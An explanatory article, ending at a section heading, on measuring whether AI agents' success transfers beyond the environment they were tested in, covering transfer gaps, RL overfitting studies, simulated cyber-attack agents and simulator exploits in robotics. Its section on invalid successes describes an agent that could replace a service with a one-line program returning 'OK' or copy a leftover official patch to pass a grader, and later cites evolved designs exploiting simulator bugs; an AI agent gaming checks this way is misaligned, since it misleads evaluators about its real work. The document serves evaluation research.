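# Testing Whether an AI Agent's Success Is General or Specific to One Environment

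## What is the difference between a general capability and a success tied to one environment?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by acting, observing what its action changed, and acting again. Most current agents have a large language model at their core. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the other components as units for perception, memory and tool use. In the paper's example, a language model can explain how to book a flight, while an agent books it by going to the airline's website, filling in the form and paying. Researchers measure how good an agent is by its success rate, the share of its attempts at set tasks that meet all the criteria for success.

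Every success rate comes from a test with particular software and a particular arrangement of files and tools. The agent may have a skill that works elsewhere, or it may depend on details of that set-up, and the score could be the same in either case. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the agent somewhere else or who reads the score as a warning of harm the agent could do.

An agent's environment is everything it acts on during a test: the software or simulator, its data, its tools and its rules. A configuration is one specific setup of an environment, including the software build, the names and sizes of things in it, the interface and any defences.

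Some of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that depends on the results, and shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. The resulting behaviour is its policy, which *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) defines as a mapping from states of the environment to actions. A language-model agent has a policy in roughly the same sense, but its next action usually depends on everything it has seen so far, not only on the current state.

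In most of machine learning, researchers test a model on held-out data, which they kept out of its training, but reinforcement learning long lacked such a test. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that popular benchmarks such as the Atari video games evaluate a policy in the same environment it was trained in. Witty and colleagues call good performance in the training environment "repetition" and rank it as the weakest form of generalisation. In their experiment, filling in one line on a game board cut a trained agent's reward by an order of magnitude.

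The reason for testing on held-back evidence predates computers. Philosophers of science distinguish accommodation, where a theory fits evidence used to build it, from prediction, where it fits evidence that was not used. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, apply the distinction to machine learning and find that the line blurs. Whether an output counts as a prediction depends on how the patterns in the new input relate to the patterns on which training selected the model, and by that standard they think most successful outputs lean towards accommodation. So a test that nobody has run before can still require very little beyond what the model learned in training.

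For agents, the useful contrast is between visible configurations and held-out variants. A visible configuration is one the developers used to train, tune or select the agent. A held-out variant has the same task but different details, and the evaluators keep it from the agent and its developers until the final test.

### A repaired web service

Suppose an agent is asked to repair a web service, a program that answers requests over a network, that crashes whenever it starts. The agent reads the error log, works out that the service is not loading its settings, and writes a patch that loads them from /srv/app/settings.conf. The service now starts and answers requests, and the grader records a success. But the patch works only because the settings file is at that path. On an otherwise identical machine where the file is in another folder, the patched service would still crash.

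Real agents have depended on details specific to one environment. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) examines STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. STeP scored 35.8%, more than double the best baseline in WebArena's own paper. For tasks that involved visiting a Reddit user's profile, its developers had hard-coded a rule that added "/user/" and the user's name to the current web address. The rule would fail if the site reorganised its addresses. This design made sense for STeP's developers, who had set out to handle fixed tasks known in advance, but 35.8% could mislead someone who used it to predict how well the agent would do on real websites.

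### Success rates over a population of variants

For a variant v, p(v) is the probability that the agent completes the task when started afresh on v. It is a probability because language-model agents behave differently from run to run. Evaluators estimate p(v) by running the agent on v several times and taking the share of runs that succeed.

To get from single variants to a statement about the agent, evaluators need a population of variants and a weight w(v) for each one (how common that arrangement is in practice, for instance), with the weights adding up to 1. The average success rate is then

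P = Σ w(v) p(v), summed over all variants in the population,

and the transfer gap is

transfer gap = P(visible configurations) − P(held-out variants).

Kirk and colleagues give the reinforcement-learning counterpart, which uses average reward instead of success rate and "contexts" instead of variants. A context is the seed or list of parameters that fixes one level of a game. In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range of levels the generator can produce.

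Suppose two agents both repair the visible web service 80% of the time, so those scores give no reason to prefer either. On held-out variants, agent A succeeds 78% of the time and agent B 10%, which makes their transfer gaps 2 and 70 percentage points. Perhaps A searches for the settings file before it writes anything, while B uses the path that was correct throughout its training.

The gap is of little use without the scores used to calculate it. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time in every environment has a gap of zero, and Kirk and colleagues warn that a policy that acts at random does too. An agent that generalises badly can also show no gap if the test variants are easy.

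B's 10% also depends on the mix of held-out variants. Suppose B succeeds 80% of the time when the file is at the old path, and never otherwise. Then a 10% score means that one in eight held-out variants kept the old path. If half had kept it, B would have scored 40%, and its gap would have shrunk from 70 points to 40 with no change in the agent. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example, in which an agent finds its way to a reward in 50 of 100 trials and the evaluators then add 1,000 trials with the reward straight ahead. If the agent passes all of those, its success rate rises to about 95%, though it navigates no better than before.

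Calling an agent "general" is informative only if the claim specifies which tasks and settings it covers. Zhang and colleagues found two groups of researchers who both claimed generality for household agents, one because their agents could handle objects in various indoor scenes, the other because their agents could navigate indoors and outdoors. These claims can both be true because they are about different abilities and settings. Zhang and colleagues want each study to state the range of tasks and settings in which its agent performs consistently well. Kirk and colleagues go further and call "improving generalisation" underspecified unless it comes with assumptions, since a change that helps in some settings may hurt in others.

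Naming the population also means deciding which details can change without changing the task. Burnell and colleagues separate features that should affect difficulty, such as fog for a self-driving car, from features that should not, such as the colour of an obstacle. Which group a feature belongs to depends on the capability, since colour matters a good deal when the object is a traffic light. For web-service repair, the choice of folder for the settings file surely should not affect difficulty, but deleting the file would make the task different and harder.

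With a population in hand, generality comes in degrees. *AI Agents That Matter* sorts 17 agent benchmarks by how general an agent they seem meant to find, and asks what each ought to hold out:

| Intended generality | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| One task, conditions fixed | New cases of the same sort | 1 of 1 |
| One task, conditions may shift | Cases from shifted conditions | 3 of 6 |
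| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Many domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

That makes 5 of 17 in 2024, a generous count because it includes benchmarks whose designers had only announced a held-out set. Repairing the same fault under different file layouts belongs in the second row, while repairing any fault in any web service belongs in the third. An agent that can do the former might still be far from able to do the latter. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another scale, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who objected to an earlier split into "narrow" and "general" and proposed five levels. An agent at the lowest level masters a single game but cannot manage even its close relatives, and one at the highest handles every cognitive task humans do.

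### Brittle, invalid and lucky successes

B found the fault on the visible machine and fixed it, and the service ran. This is a brittle success, one in which the agent does the task as intended but fails on held-out variants.

An invalid success is one that the agent scores without doing the task. For example, if the grader checks only that the service's address returns an "OK" code, the agent could replace the whole service with a one-line program that always returns that code. The agent could also find the official patch in a folder that had not been cleared, and copy it. Testing on held-out variants may not reveal invalid successes. The one-line program would pass on every variant whose grader has the same flawed check, so its transfer gap could be zero. Evaluators therefore have to look at what the agent did.

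An agent can also succeed by luck. If it cannot diagnose the crash, it might pick one of five plausible edits at random and hit the right one, but on repeated runs on the identical machine it would fail four times in five. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this separately from brittleness. To measure consistency, they run each task five times with nothing changed. To measure robustness to the environment, they alter details that leave the meaning intact (the order of fields, date formats, the names of parameters) and divide the accuracy after the change by the accuracy before it. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, consistency was low, but most models were almost as accurate in the altered environments as in the originals. The paper tested only format changes in the tools' interfaces, at what it calls medium intensity, and acknowledges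 that these cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice. Still, the result suggests that an agent's failure after a format change may be due more to bad luck than to the change.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses two measures that show the role of luck: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. For an agent with p(v) = 0.8 and five independent attempts, pass@5 is above 99.9% and pass^5 is about 33%. According to the paper, published scores too often rest on a single run. A single run is a poor basis for any claim about transfer. If an agent's true success rate is 80% on both the visible configuration and the variant, one run on each will produce a success on the first and a failure on the second 16% of the time, which looks just like brittleness.

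### Moving the patch or moving the agent

Evaluators can test either the agent's patch or the agent itself on a variant. Solution transfer means that the patch still works there unchanged. Process transfer means that the agent solves the task again when it starts afresh on the variant.

An agent's process can transfer to a new environment when its patch does not, and the reverse can also happen. The patch with the fixed path fails on a machine that keeps its settings in a different folder. Agent A, started on that machine, may well find the settings file and write a second patch, but that patch would have the new path fixed in it and so would not transfer either. Another agent might write a patch that gets the location of the settings from the operating system, which works on every machine. If that agent found the fix only because the visible machine's error log identified the faulty line,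 it would fail on a variant with a less detailed log.

A company that will install one patch on a thousand servers needs solution transfer, while a company that wants to use the agent for its next thousand repairs needs process transfer. Since p(v) counts fresh attempts by the agent, it measures process transfer.

### New tasks in the old environment

Testing an agent on held-out tasks is not enough if the environment stays the same. For example, the agent might be asked to raise the upload limit, point the service at another database, or turn on detailed logging. None of these tasks appeared in training, but they all require editing the same file at the same path, so B, which always writes to that path, passes them all. A detail that stays the same in both training and testing cannot lower the score, however much the agent relies on it.

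The report on *SIMA 2* (2025), a Google agent that plays video games from the screen with keyboard and mouse, treats success on held-out tasks in familiar games as evidence that the agent is more "performant", and uses games absent from training to test whether it is more "general". The distinction matters because success in familiar games may not carry over to new ones. The predecessor, SIMA 1, had about half of SIMA 2's success rate in familiar games. But on a set of tasks in Minecraft, which was new to both agents, SIMA 1 completed only two types of task, while SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using separate environments, as well as separate tasks, for training and testing.

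### The look-up table

Suppose an agent is only a lookup table that lists, for each situation in the test, an action that leads to success. *AI Agents That Matter* observes that such a table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. It could do nothing in a situation outside the list. Its test results would be indistinguishable from an expert's, so success on the test is not enough to show that an agent can do that kind of task in general.

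The philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to argue that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour and still differ in the processing behind it, and that the processing bears on whether the behaviour is intelligent. Evaluators can mostly leave that question alone, because a table with a correct entry for every variant in the population would have a high p(v) throughout, which is general enough for someone who just wants working web services. But such a table would be implausibly large. Twenty yes-or-no details already yield more than a million configurations, each with its own branching course of events.

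Generalizing from an agent's score on a set of test variants requires assuming that neither the agent nor its developers had seen them. It also requires assuming that the evaluators drew the variants at random from the population they named. Random sampling can justify extending the result to the rest of that population, but no further. A good score on a second population supports claims about that population, and extending those claims to a third requires a separate argument.

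*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it when it "tried". The paper illustrates the problem of evidence with a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. If the examiners show him only Yuan vases, his successes are evidence that he can judge Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Otherwise they are evidence of a narrower ability. Similarly, an agent's 80% success rate on the visible machine is evidence that it can repair services whose settings are at /srv/app/settings.conf. How far that evidence extends to other machines depends on how closely they resemble the visible one.

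## What happened when trained reinforcement-learning agents met changed environments?

Around 2018, several research groups began testing trained agents in changed versions of their training environments. The agents were neural networks that learned one game or maze from scratch, usually from the pixels on the screen. Such agents have learned far less than a language model has, but they suit this question well because the experimenters control everything they were trained on.

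### The overfitting studies of 2018

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that do not hold for new ones. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Chiyuan Zhang, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues looked for this in agents trained on computer-generated mazes. The agents had a high capacity to memorise the mazes they trained on, according to the summary by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Two popular precautions, making the game occasionally repeat the agent's last action and varying the starting point, often failed to prevent this memorisation.

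In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Torrado and colleagues trained agents on program-generated levels of simple video games. The agents regularly overfitted to the mix of levels used in training. Their performance on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had produced the training levels.

Witty and colleagues tested an agent on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player avoids five enemies and earns points the first time it travels along each segment of a grid. The agent lost most of its reward when one line was already filled in at the start. A filled segment leaves less to do, so the changed start was, if anything, closer to a finished level. No sequence of moves could have produced that position, because normal play always starts with an empty board.

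Witty and colleagues use "extrapolation" for good performance in positions the agent cannot reach, and "interpolation" for good performance in positions it could reach but doesn't when it follows its own policy. Unreachable positions are useful to an evaluator who has no record of the training, because they are certain to be new to the agent. A changed start might be harder in itself, so Witty and colleagues also trained new agents on each changed start to see what score was possible there.

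### CoinRun and Procgen

Testing an agent on one altered board can reveal a failure, but not how much training variety would have prevented it. To measure that, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the far left and has to reach a coin on the far right without touching an obstacle. A program turns any number, called a seed, into one fixed level, so the researchers could train agents on as many levels as they liked and test them on levels that the same program generated from other seeds.

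The researchers trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new random level in every episode. Each agent played for 256 million steps, and they repeated the experiment five times with each of two networks. The scores below are percentages of levels solved.

| Training levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
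|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| New level each episode | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

With 100 training levels, both networks had a transfer gap of about 33 percentage points. With 4,000 levels, the gap was 12 points for the smaller network and 2 for the larger one. Only part of the smaller network's improvement came from better scores on new levels. The rest came from a 10-point drop in its score on training levels, as the set became too large to memorise.

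The number of training environments agents needed to perform equally well in new ones also depended on the task. In a maze game by the same researchers, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes and 87% of new ones. The gap disappeared only when agents trained on 128,000 mazes.

Cobbe and colleagues then tried regularisation, which means techniques that discourage a network from fitting accidental details. Using the larger network and 500 levels, they penalised large weights (L2 regularisation), switched off random parts of the network during training (dropout), covered patches of the screen with coloured rectangles (data augmentation), and rescaled the network's internal signals (batch normalisation). Each method improved performance on new levels, though dropout helped less than L2 regularisation. Combining the three methods other than dropout worked only slightly better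 than using one of them, perhaps because they all address much the same weakness.

Adding randomness helped more than any of these. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or rewarded the agent for varying its actions. This benefit is hard to reconcile with the 2018 maze results, where added randomness often failed to stop memorisation. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary a good deal between environments, and it would be unwise to count on it in a new one.

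*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the method from a single game, CoinRun, to the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. The standard 200 training levels are for the easy setting, and the paper recommends 500 for the hard one. The main remedy tested was a larger network, which improved performance on new levels.

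The Procgen paper also has an experiment that imitates the usual Atari set-up. The agent plays levels in a fixed order, moving to the next each time it succeeds, until it fails. In most games, the agents' training scores rose steadily and they became competent on the first several levels. But when the researchers shuffled the order at test time, so that the agents met unfamiliar levels from the beginning, the agents performed as if they had learned almost nothing about the game.

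Training on more levels helps an agent handle the kinds of variation that the level generator produces, but not necessarily other kinds. In CoinRun, for example, the generator always places the coin at the far right, so even unlimited levels can't show whether an agent would look for a coin elsewhere. Later benchmarks therefore changed features that had stayed constant during training.

### Easier versions of games the agents had mastered

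An agent may fail on a changed game just because the change made the game harder. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to avoid this problem by making the games easier. Their tool, HackAtari, alters an Atari game's memory while it runs, so they could stop the cars, recolour the player or remove the enemies. They took agents trained for 200 million frames on the original games, ran them unchanged on the altered ones, and had non-expert people play both versions. PPO and IMPALA in the table are two common training methods.

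| Game and change | PPO agent | IMPALA agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong: opponent freezes while the ball approaches the player | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing: player's character turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

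The result in Pong has the clearest explanation. The computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle's position closely matches the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that agents use the opponent's position to decide where to move. When the opponent freezes, its position no longer tracks the ball, although the ball is as visible as before. Relying on the opponent this way differs from exploiting errors in a simulator's physics, because Pong is working as intended.

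The Kangaroo result is harder to interpret. The player, a mother kangaroo, is supposed to reach her joey but also earns points for punching monkeys, and Delfosse and colleagues note that the agents preferred punching. Removing the monkeys therefore removed what the agents had learned to pursue. Their score of zero still means that they never rescued the joey, even with the route unguarded, but the cause may be the goal they learned more than a lack of climbing ability.

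The failures were widespread but not universal. IMPALA coped with the changes to Freeway and stayed above the expert human level on average across all the variations, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Colour changes had little effect on agents that received the positions or outlines of objects instead of raw pixels. In Boxing, one such agent scored 96 with either colour. These agents still failed under most changes to the rules of play, and all of them scored zero in Kangaroo without enemies.

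The comparison with people has weaknesses. Participants trained on the original game for at least 10 minutes, played it for another 15, and then got the altered version, so some of their improvement may come from practice. They could also keep learning during the 15 minutes of the altered game, while the agents could not. Their scores also had less room to fall, since the average person was bad at Pong both before and after the change. The human scores are more useful as evidence that most of the altered games were no harder than the originals, which is what the experiment needed. People also did worse on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze, dropping from 997 points to 674, so the agents' failure there is weaker evidence that their skill was specific to the original game.

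### One visual change at a time

Stopping the cars in Freeway changes both how the game looks and how it works. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) changes only how its game looks. A character runs and jumps to the right through a simple two-dimensional world. Each test alters one visual parameter, such as the background or the lighting, while the layout, movement rules and rewards stay fixed.

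This allows an exact statement about where any loss comes from. Let s be the true state of the game, o the image on the screen, and π(a | o) the probability that the policy takes action a when it receives that image. A visual configuration ξ determines which images can represent each state, with probabilities O_ξ(o | s). Averaging over those images gives the agent's effective behaviour in state s:

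π_ξ(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s), summed over all images o.

Since ξ does not affect movement or reward, running the agent in configuration ξ is equivalent to running π_ξ in the underlying game. Any difference in success between two configurations therefore comes from a difference in the agent's behaviour in the same game. This holds if the agent reacts only to the current image, as the main agents in this study did. It does not show whether a better agent could have coped, since heavy visual noise might hide an obstacle from any agent.

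The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test configurations in six groups, and Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten PPO agents for each pair. Changing the character's appearance had a fairly small effect, lowering average success from 76% to 60%. New backgrounds lowered it from 90% to 42%, new lighting effects from 82% to 16%, and image filters such as changed brightness or hue from 83% to 11%.

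Results varied widely around the averages. Agents that trained against a black background succeeded 90% of the time there and 7% against purple. For agents that trained with one photograph as the background, the success rate fell only from 94% to 85% with a different photograph, and for those that trained with three, it didn't fall at all. Training against a plain background may not have required the network to learn to ignore what was behind the obstacles.

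Removing all colour from the image cut the agents' success rate from 100% to 2%, though they still covered 87% of their former distance. Most of them ran well but missed the finish. A policy that ignores the screen and always jumps to the right would have reached the finish 59% of the time in any of these visual configurations, though it would have incurred heavy penalties for jumping. After a change of filter, the trained agents' success rate was often lower than that.

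If anything, these scores overstate how well the agents did, because the paper uses the best result that each run reached at any point in training, separately for each configuration and measure. An evaluator with a real held-out variant cannot pick the best moment after seeing the test scores. However, Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs after a trial with the same kind of agent, to get a mix of mild and severe failures. The size of the average drop partly reflects that choice, and they warn that other agents may find different changes difficult.

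Covering parts of the training images with random colours, much as in CoinRun, helped in seven of the eight hardest pairs, but large gaps remained. With four added lights, success rose from 4% to 23%.

### New addresses on the same network

Names in software often change. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (March 2026), Ondřej, Shin and colleagues tested what happens when only the network addresses change. They used NetSecGame, a simulator in which an agent plays an attacker on a company network. The agent starts on an office machine and succeeds if it moves a particular piece of data from a server to a machine outside the network within 100 steps. It sees only the parts of the network it has discovered.

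The researchers made six versions of one network that differed only in their numerical addresses. The machines, services, connection rules and goal stayed the same. Five were visible configurations and the sixth was held out. An agent that has learned which kind of machine to look for should be unaffected by the change, but one that has learned a list of addresses has the same problem as the repair agent that always writes its patch for one folder.

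| Agent | What it works from | Success on visible configurations | Success on the held-out variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any valid action | – | 6% |
| DDQN | Full text of the observation, turned into numbers | 100% | 0% |
| DQN, two versions | 12 features without addresses | 25% and 35%, in a separate control | 2–3% |
| Concept-based Q-learning | Roles of machines instead of addresses | About 95% at the end of most training runs | 65.5% |
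| MAML | The same 12 features, plus practice on the variant | 35–42% late in training | 40% |
| LLM-BERT | Language model's analysis, with smaller trained models choosing the action | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| ReAct | Prompted language model, no training on the game | – | 95.1% |

#### The DDQN agent and its embeddings

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A double deep Q-network (DDQN) adds a second network to keep the estimates from being too high.

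The DDQN agent in this study received each observation as text. A small language model converted the text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and the agent used this embedding to estimate the value of its actions. The agent's fall from 100% to 0% is the largest possible transfer gap.

To find out why, Ondřej and colleagues took situations from the same scenario, wrote them with four different address ranges, and computed the embeddings. They plotted these with UMAP, which draws long lists of numbers as points on a flat map. The points formed four separate clusters, one for each address range. Situations that were equivalent for the task lay far apart because their addresses differed. With a new range, the agent's network would receive numbers unlike any it had trained on, and its training had not determined how it should respond to them.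 On the held-out variant, the agent stayed almost entirely in the early, exploratory phase of the task.

This explanation is plausible, but the map alone doesn't prove it. UMAP can exaggerate the distance between groups, and it can't show what the agent would have done with better embeddings. A direct test would replace every address with a neutral label before computing the embeddings, and then train the agent again. Another possible cause is that the agent chose from a fixed list of complete actions, addresses included, so its preferences may have become tied to particular entries in that list.

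The 100% is also in some doubt, because a later passage of the paper gives the agent's success on a visible configuration as zero. Both figures could be right if the agent, which trained on the five versions one after another, reached 100% on each but lost its skill on the earlier ones. That would still suggest that its learning was specific to addresses, but the agent would have had less to transfer than a perfect score on five networks implies.

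#### What the same-network control rules out

The two DQN agents, which differ in how they store past experience, scored 2–3% on the held-out variant, below the random agent. Because scores that low could mean the agents had never learned the task, Ondřej and colleagues ran a control. They trained each kind of agent on one network for 1,000 episodes, then tested it on the same network with learning switched off. One version succeeded 25% of the time and the other 35%, so this kind of agent, with these 12 features, can learn the task in the simulator to some degree.

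The control can't show that new addresses caused the drop, because its agents had trained on one network while those in the main test had trained on five, and training on five may have gone worse. The right comparison would test the same agent, with learning switched off, on one of its five training networks and on the sixth. The paper's analysis of behaviour includes such a run for one of the DQN agents, and describes its success on the visible network as lower than the random agent's. If so, most of the failure was present before any address changed.

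The agent's 12 input features include the number of services on a machine and whether the agent already controls it, but no addresses. If the six networks really differ only in their addresses, the agent should do about equally well on all of them. This makes it even harder to believe that addresses affected its performance. The paper treats the DQN result as a failure to generalise, though it might be better described as a failure of training.

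Even a perfect control on a visible network would not rule out that the sixth network is harder. The random agent's mix of actions over time is some evidence against this, because it looked much the same on visible and held-out networks, as one would expect if they were equally difficult. Training a fresh agent on the sixth network alone, as Witty and colleagues did with their changed starting positions, would be stronger evidence.

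#### Agents designed to transfer

Before learning, the concept-based agent translates each machine's address into a description, such as "an internal machine under my control that offers this service". It then learns which descriptions to act on. After the agent chooses an action, a translator picks a real machine that fits the description. The agent's 65.5% result is an average over 100 random seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points.

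That is far better than DDQN, but well below the 95% at which four of the agent's five training runs stopped. Stopping a run as soon as it passes a threshold tends to select a moment when the score is high by chance, which would account for some of the difference. Random choices between machines with the same description may also have made the agent's results less stable. Even an agent that ignores addresses can evidently perform much worse in testing than in training.

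MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) trains a network to be a good starting point for further learning, so that it needs only a little practice in a new environment. On the held-out variant, the agent practised for 150 episodes, adjusted itself three times, and then won 40% of the 350 scored episodes. The chance to practise was not enough by itself, since Reptile, another meta-learning agent that used the same features and could also practise, won under 3%.

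#### Language-model agents

The ReAct agent uses a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to reason in writing about the situation and then choose an action. It won 250 of 263 episodes (95%) on the held-out variant. In 12 of the 13 losses, it used up its allowance of invalid actions, typically after repeating itself. The paper reports a margin of ±22 points on the win rate and interprets it as a sign that the agent is erratic. But any agent that wins 95% of its episodes would have a standard deviation of 22 points when each episode is scored 0 or 100. The uncertainty in the average is much smaller, about 3 points either way for this one network.

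The ReAct agent's 95.1% shows that an agent that learned its skills elsewhere can handle these addresses. It is not evidence that learning on five of the networks carried over to a sixth, because the agent had not trained on any of the six. Finding out whether the result holds for larger changes requires testing language-model agents in unfamiliar environments.

LLM-BERT is more informative about transfer because it did train on the five networks. It keeps the language model's written analysis but uses smaller models, trained on records of the ReAct agent's play, to choose actions. Its scores of 52.2% and 51.6% differ by 0.6 points, so the change of addresses barely affected its performance, which was mediocre on both networks.

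#### Why the ranking does not identify a cause

It is tempting to read the table as a contest between methods, with language models first, abstraction second and ordinary reinforcement learning last. The agents did not compete on equal terms:

- ReAct brought everything its language model had learned in pretraining, and its prompt contained the rules of the environment and examples of valid actions.
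- The concept-based agent had hand-written rules that removed pointless actions, and about 331,000 training episodes.
- The DQN agents had 5,000 training episodes.
- DDQN knew the complete list of possible actions in advance, which the others did not.
- MAML and Reptile alone could learn on the held-out variant before the part of the test that counted.

Ondřej and colleagues acknowledge this and do not attribute the differences to any single component. The closest to a fair comparison is between DQN and MAML, which use the same 12 features. But MAML also had 20 times as many training episodes, a different learning method and practice on the test network, and any of these could explain its advantage of about 37 points. The researchers could isolate the effect of the address-free descriptions by running the concept-based agent twice, once with descriptions and once with raw addresses, keeping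 the training and the rules for removing actions the same.

All the held-out results also come from one assignment of addresses. Hundreds of episodes give a precise score for that assignment but can't show how much the score would vary across others. The paper recommends testing on more assignments.

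## How do agents exploit errors in simulators, and what did robotics do about it?

Training a controller on a physical robot is slow and can damage the robot, so developers often train the controller in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings would move. For such a controller, the physical world is the held-out variant. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments, for instance in friction, camera images or the delay before a motor responds. The performance gap is the difference in how well the same controller does in the two environments, which is a transfer gap.

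A large reality gap doesn't have to cause a large performance gap, because a policy may not depend on the details that the simulator gets wrong. But training tends to produce a policy that depends on those details if doing so raises the score.

### Controllers that used false physics

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolved designs that exploited errors in simulators. The accounts come from researchers whose programs copy and mutate the best-scoring designs over many generations.

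In work from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and selected them for swimming. His simulator calculated motion with the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each short time step. The error is small for slow movements but builds up for fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated error drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

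Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground during one long step before the simulator registered a collision and pushed them back out. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. To stop this, the researchers raised the minimum body size, increased damping at the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

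Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier, and got nearly perfect scores almost immediately. The software applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. This success is invalid because the braking force was actually enormous. The swimmers are harder to classify because they did cross the simulated water, though an arithmetic error supplied much of the propulsion.

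*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) compares how nine navigation models performed in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, with how they performed on a real robot. Simulated robots slid along walls when they hit them, and trained agents used this to take routes that seemed to pass through walls. The real robot's bump sensors made it stop on contact. The correlation between success in simulation and success in reality was only 0.18. Simulated scores became more predictive after the researchers disabled sliding.

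### Simulation optimisation bias

Developers can repair errors like these once they notice them. But choosing the policy with the best simulated score leads developers to overestimate its performance even if no simulator has a flaw that favours a particular policy. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call this effect the simulation optimisation bias and analyse it in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*.

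Let ξ be the physical parameters of one simulator, such as its masses and friction, and J(θ, ξ) the expected score of policy θ in it. J(θ) is the policy's average over the full population of simulators. Developers can run only n simulators drawn from that population, so they choose the policy with the highest sample average,

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ), summed over the n simulators.

The bias is the expected top score on the sample minus the best score achievable over the population:

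bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0,

where both maxima are over all policies and E averages over possible draws of n simulators.

The bias cannot be negative. Let θ* be the policy with the highest true value. On any sample, the top score is at least as high as the score of θ*, because θ* is one of the candidates. Averaged over all samples, the score of θ* equals its true value, so the average top score is at least that value.

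For example, suppose ten policies all have a true score of 50, and each simulator adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each policy's score. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score on one simulator is about 65. Averaging each policy's scores over four simulators halves the standard deviation to 5, and the top score falls to about 58.

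| Simulators used for selection | Standard deviation of each average | Expected top score | The winner on new simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 65.4 | 50 |
| 4 | 5 | 57.7 | 50 |
| 25 | 2 | 53.1 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 51.5 | 50 |

Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected top score cannot rise as the number of simulators grows. It does rise with the number of candidates, which matters when developers repeatedly select on the same feedback. In this example the policies are equally good, so only the winner's score is misleading. If they differed in quality, the winner might also be worse than the best policy, and its score on new simulators would drop by that shortfall as well as by the bias.

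Using more simulators doesn't remove an error that they all share. Suppose one of the ten policies exploits a flaw present in every simulator, and this adds 20 points to its score. That policy averages 70 whether it is tested on one simulator or a hundred, but would still average only 50 on a real robot. With a hundred simulators, it is almost certain to score highest, since the others reach only about 51. Testing it on new simulators from the same population would not reveal the problem. Sims's swimmers had this problem, because every creature he evaluated swam in a simulation with the same faulty arithmetic.

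### Adding noise to the simulator

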